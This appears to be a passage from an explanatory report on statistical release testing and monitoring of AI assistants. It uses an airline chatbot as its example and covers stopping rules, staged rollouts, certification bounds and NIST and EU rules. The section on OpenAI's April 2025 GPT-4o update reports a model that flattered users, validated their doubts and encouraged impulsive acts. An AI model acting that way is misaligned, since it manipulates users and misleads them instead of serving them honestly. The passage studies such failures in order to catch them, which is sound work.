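These bounds assume that the airline detects every leak. A program can do much of the detection by checking whether a reply contains a booking reference that belongs to someone other than the logged-in customer.

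For leaks, a simple stopping rule can be to switch off access to bookings at the first confirmed case. The total harm then depends mostly on how long confirmation takes. At a leakage rate of 0.1% and a delay of three days, about 20 more customers' data would leak at full traffic, but only one more customer's would at 5% of traffic. A staged release is therefore most valuable for failures that take time to notice. A crashed server shows up in seconds, but a false refund rule may go unnoticed until the customer files a claim weeks later, so reviewers have to read a sample of conversations every day.

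For wrong answers, a stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose staff read 200 canary conversations a day and pause the rollout if 10 or more are wrong. If the rate doubles to 4.8%, the rule triggers on about half of all days, so staff soon catch the problem. But if the rate is still 2.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is also about half. Staff should therefore investigate after a pause before abandoning the new version.

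Google recommends monitoring no more than about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users notice, because operators start to ignore a process that raises too many false alarms. It also warns against evaluating a new version by replacing the old one completely and comparing results before and after. If the airline did this in a week of storms, it couldn't tell whether the weather or the new model had caused the extra complaints.

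Best practices, validated methods and even terminology for monitoring language models after release are nascent, according to a report for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's deployment simulation includes a post-release check that compares forecast rates with live ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release rule covers only the failures that somebody thought to measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

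OpenAI's standard tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the test results and released the update.

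The A/B test measured users' approval, which flattery tends to win, so a larger test would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the flattery. Approval also helped to cause the problem, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had tested the individual changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

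By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its GPT‑4o update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the company had held the update at 5% of users, far fewer people would have received it. But a smaller group would have produced fewer complaints, and the earlier A/B test had not exposed the problem, so a longer trial might have missed it too.

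OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

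The account doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't conclude from this case that every such feeling should stop a release. It is better to turn a vague warning into a test. OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples of what felt off, then counted how often the old and new models behaved that way on a few hundred real conversations.

### Products that passed their tests and then failed

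The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about testing AI agents several times in 2026. In June, half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer, and only one in twenty fully trusted automated testing (VentureBeat, 2026). *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had had such a failure in the previous year. Kota reports a lower figure for October, when 42% of respondents who test before release said that failures had slipped past testing, and about half of those failures had reached customers.

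These surveys are good evidence that passing an internal test doesn't guarantee success, but we can't use them to estimate how often tests fail, because they count a company once whether it had one such failure or fifty. If a company released 50 features in a year and each had a 2% chance of passing its tests and then failing a customer, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%. The 61% could therefore come from tests that work well most of the time. The surveys also don't compare companies that test with companies that don't.

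The respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. With only 140 respondents, the August figure could be off by at least eight points either way even if they had been a random sample. The figures also don't form a trend. Kota puts the usual range at 42% to 52%, which excludes August's 61%. If about a fifth of October's respondents had a failure that reached customers, the share fell by two thirds in two months, although both surveys apparently asked about the past year. Differences in the questions or respondents are a much more likely explanation than a real drop.

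Respondents became more cautious about releasing changes on test results alone. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, 75% in July and 56% in August said they let some changes go live on automated results without human review, or planned to within a year. The share also fell among people who make the final purchasing decisions, so a change in the mix of respondents doesn't fully explain the drop.

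### The case for statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The product gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$.

The proposal follows aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Its advantage is that someone has to state the acceptable risk publicly before the test, and anyone can repeat the test to challenge the certificate. A developer can't satisfy the rule with paperwork about its procedures. The test also requires no access to the model's internal workings, so an independent tester could check a commercial product.

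The proposed calculation starts with small random changes to an input, such as glare added to a photograph. For each altered copy, the tester records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer, fits a bell curve to these scores, and uses it to estimate the chance of an error. The tester then averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

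$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For 3,000 tests with no failures, Hoeffding's margin is 2.2%, while the exact bound is 0.1%. With Hoeffding's margin, the airline would have to allow for about 4,500 leaks a month after the same clean leak test, instead of 200. The margin is so wide because it must hold even when results vary as much as possible, which happens at a failure rate of 50%. It also shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so reducing it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million tests.

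Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. For pass-or-fail results, developers can easily avoid this problem by using the exact bound. For Levy and Perl's target of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about $2.3\times 10^{18}$ tests, which would take 73 years at a billion a second. Even the exact bound requires 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Their example, an automatic braking system for cars, describes the steps but includes no test results. It also compares a limit per hour of driving with a failure rate per image, although the units differ.

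The scheme has further limits for language models. The bell curve often doesn't fit when the altered inputs contain typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which is accurate enough for a tolerance of 5% but not for one of 0.001%. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks, so it could cover the airline's wrong answers but not its jailbreaks. Setting a public tolerance before testing is sound even without this calculation.

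### What NIST and the EU require

No general rule from NIST or the EU sets a numerical limit on failure rates for a product like the airline's assistant. The most relevant US document, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests, and NIST accepts that such tests can't meet every objective. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

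Princeton University researchers, commenting on a NIST draft, wanted reliability thresholds to inform decisions about deployment, as they do in aviation. This would go further than the draft, which they describe as giving advice on measuring uncertainty and qualifying claims. According to the draft, assessments of serious risks may focus on the worst case.

Other guidance also leaves companies to choose their own tolerances. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, excludes the interpretation of results and adversarial testing. Another NIST draft, introduced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations build tests around their own objectives.

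The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to manage risks and demonstrate accuracy and robustness before sale. As adopted in 2024, its Article 9 also calls for testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but it does not set the thresholds. Levy and Perl argue that developers therefore lack an agreed way to prove that they comply. An ordinary airline support assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk group. The airline is still responsible for what its assistant tells customers, as Air Canada was when its assistant gave a customer the wrong refund rule, and a low average failure rate is little help in such a case.

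### Objections to fixed thresholds

Developers can game a threshold by tuning the product to the test, choosing a lenient grader or reclassifying a serious failure as a minor one. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft discusses this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Without a threshold, though, a team can approve whatever result it gets. Teams can make gaming harder by using new test questions, graders who don't answer to the product team and definitions of severity that nobody can change after the test.

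Putting a price on severity is harder. The airline may know how much compensation it pays for a refund error, but its accounts don't show the harm to a passenger stranded overnight with a child. A company that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk to other people. It can check how much a decision depends on the price it assigns to an error. In the refund example, the model saves $3 per request but its error rate is three percentage points higher than that of staff, so staff should keep the work if an error is priced above $100. For harms such as a stalker obtaining someone's travel plans, no price is credible, and a hard limit on access is more defensible than a calculation.

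New uses are the hardest to plan for. OpenAI found that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that was much less common a year earlier and that its testing had not focused on. The airline's customers might start asking whether they are fit to fly after surgery, and the 2.4% would not apply to those questions. The airline can have reviewers check each week's traffic for new topics and send conversations on those topics to staff until it has tested the assistant on them.
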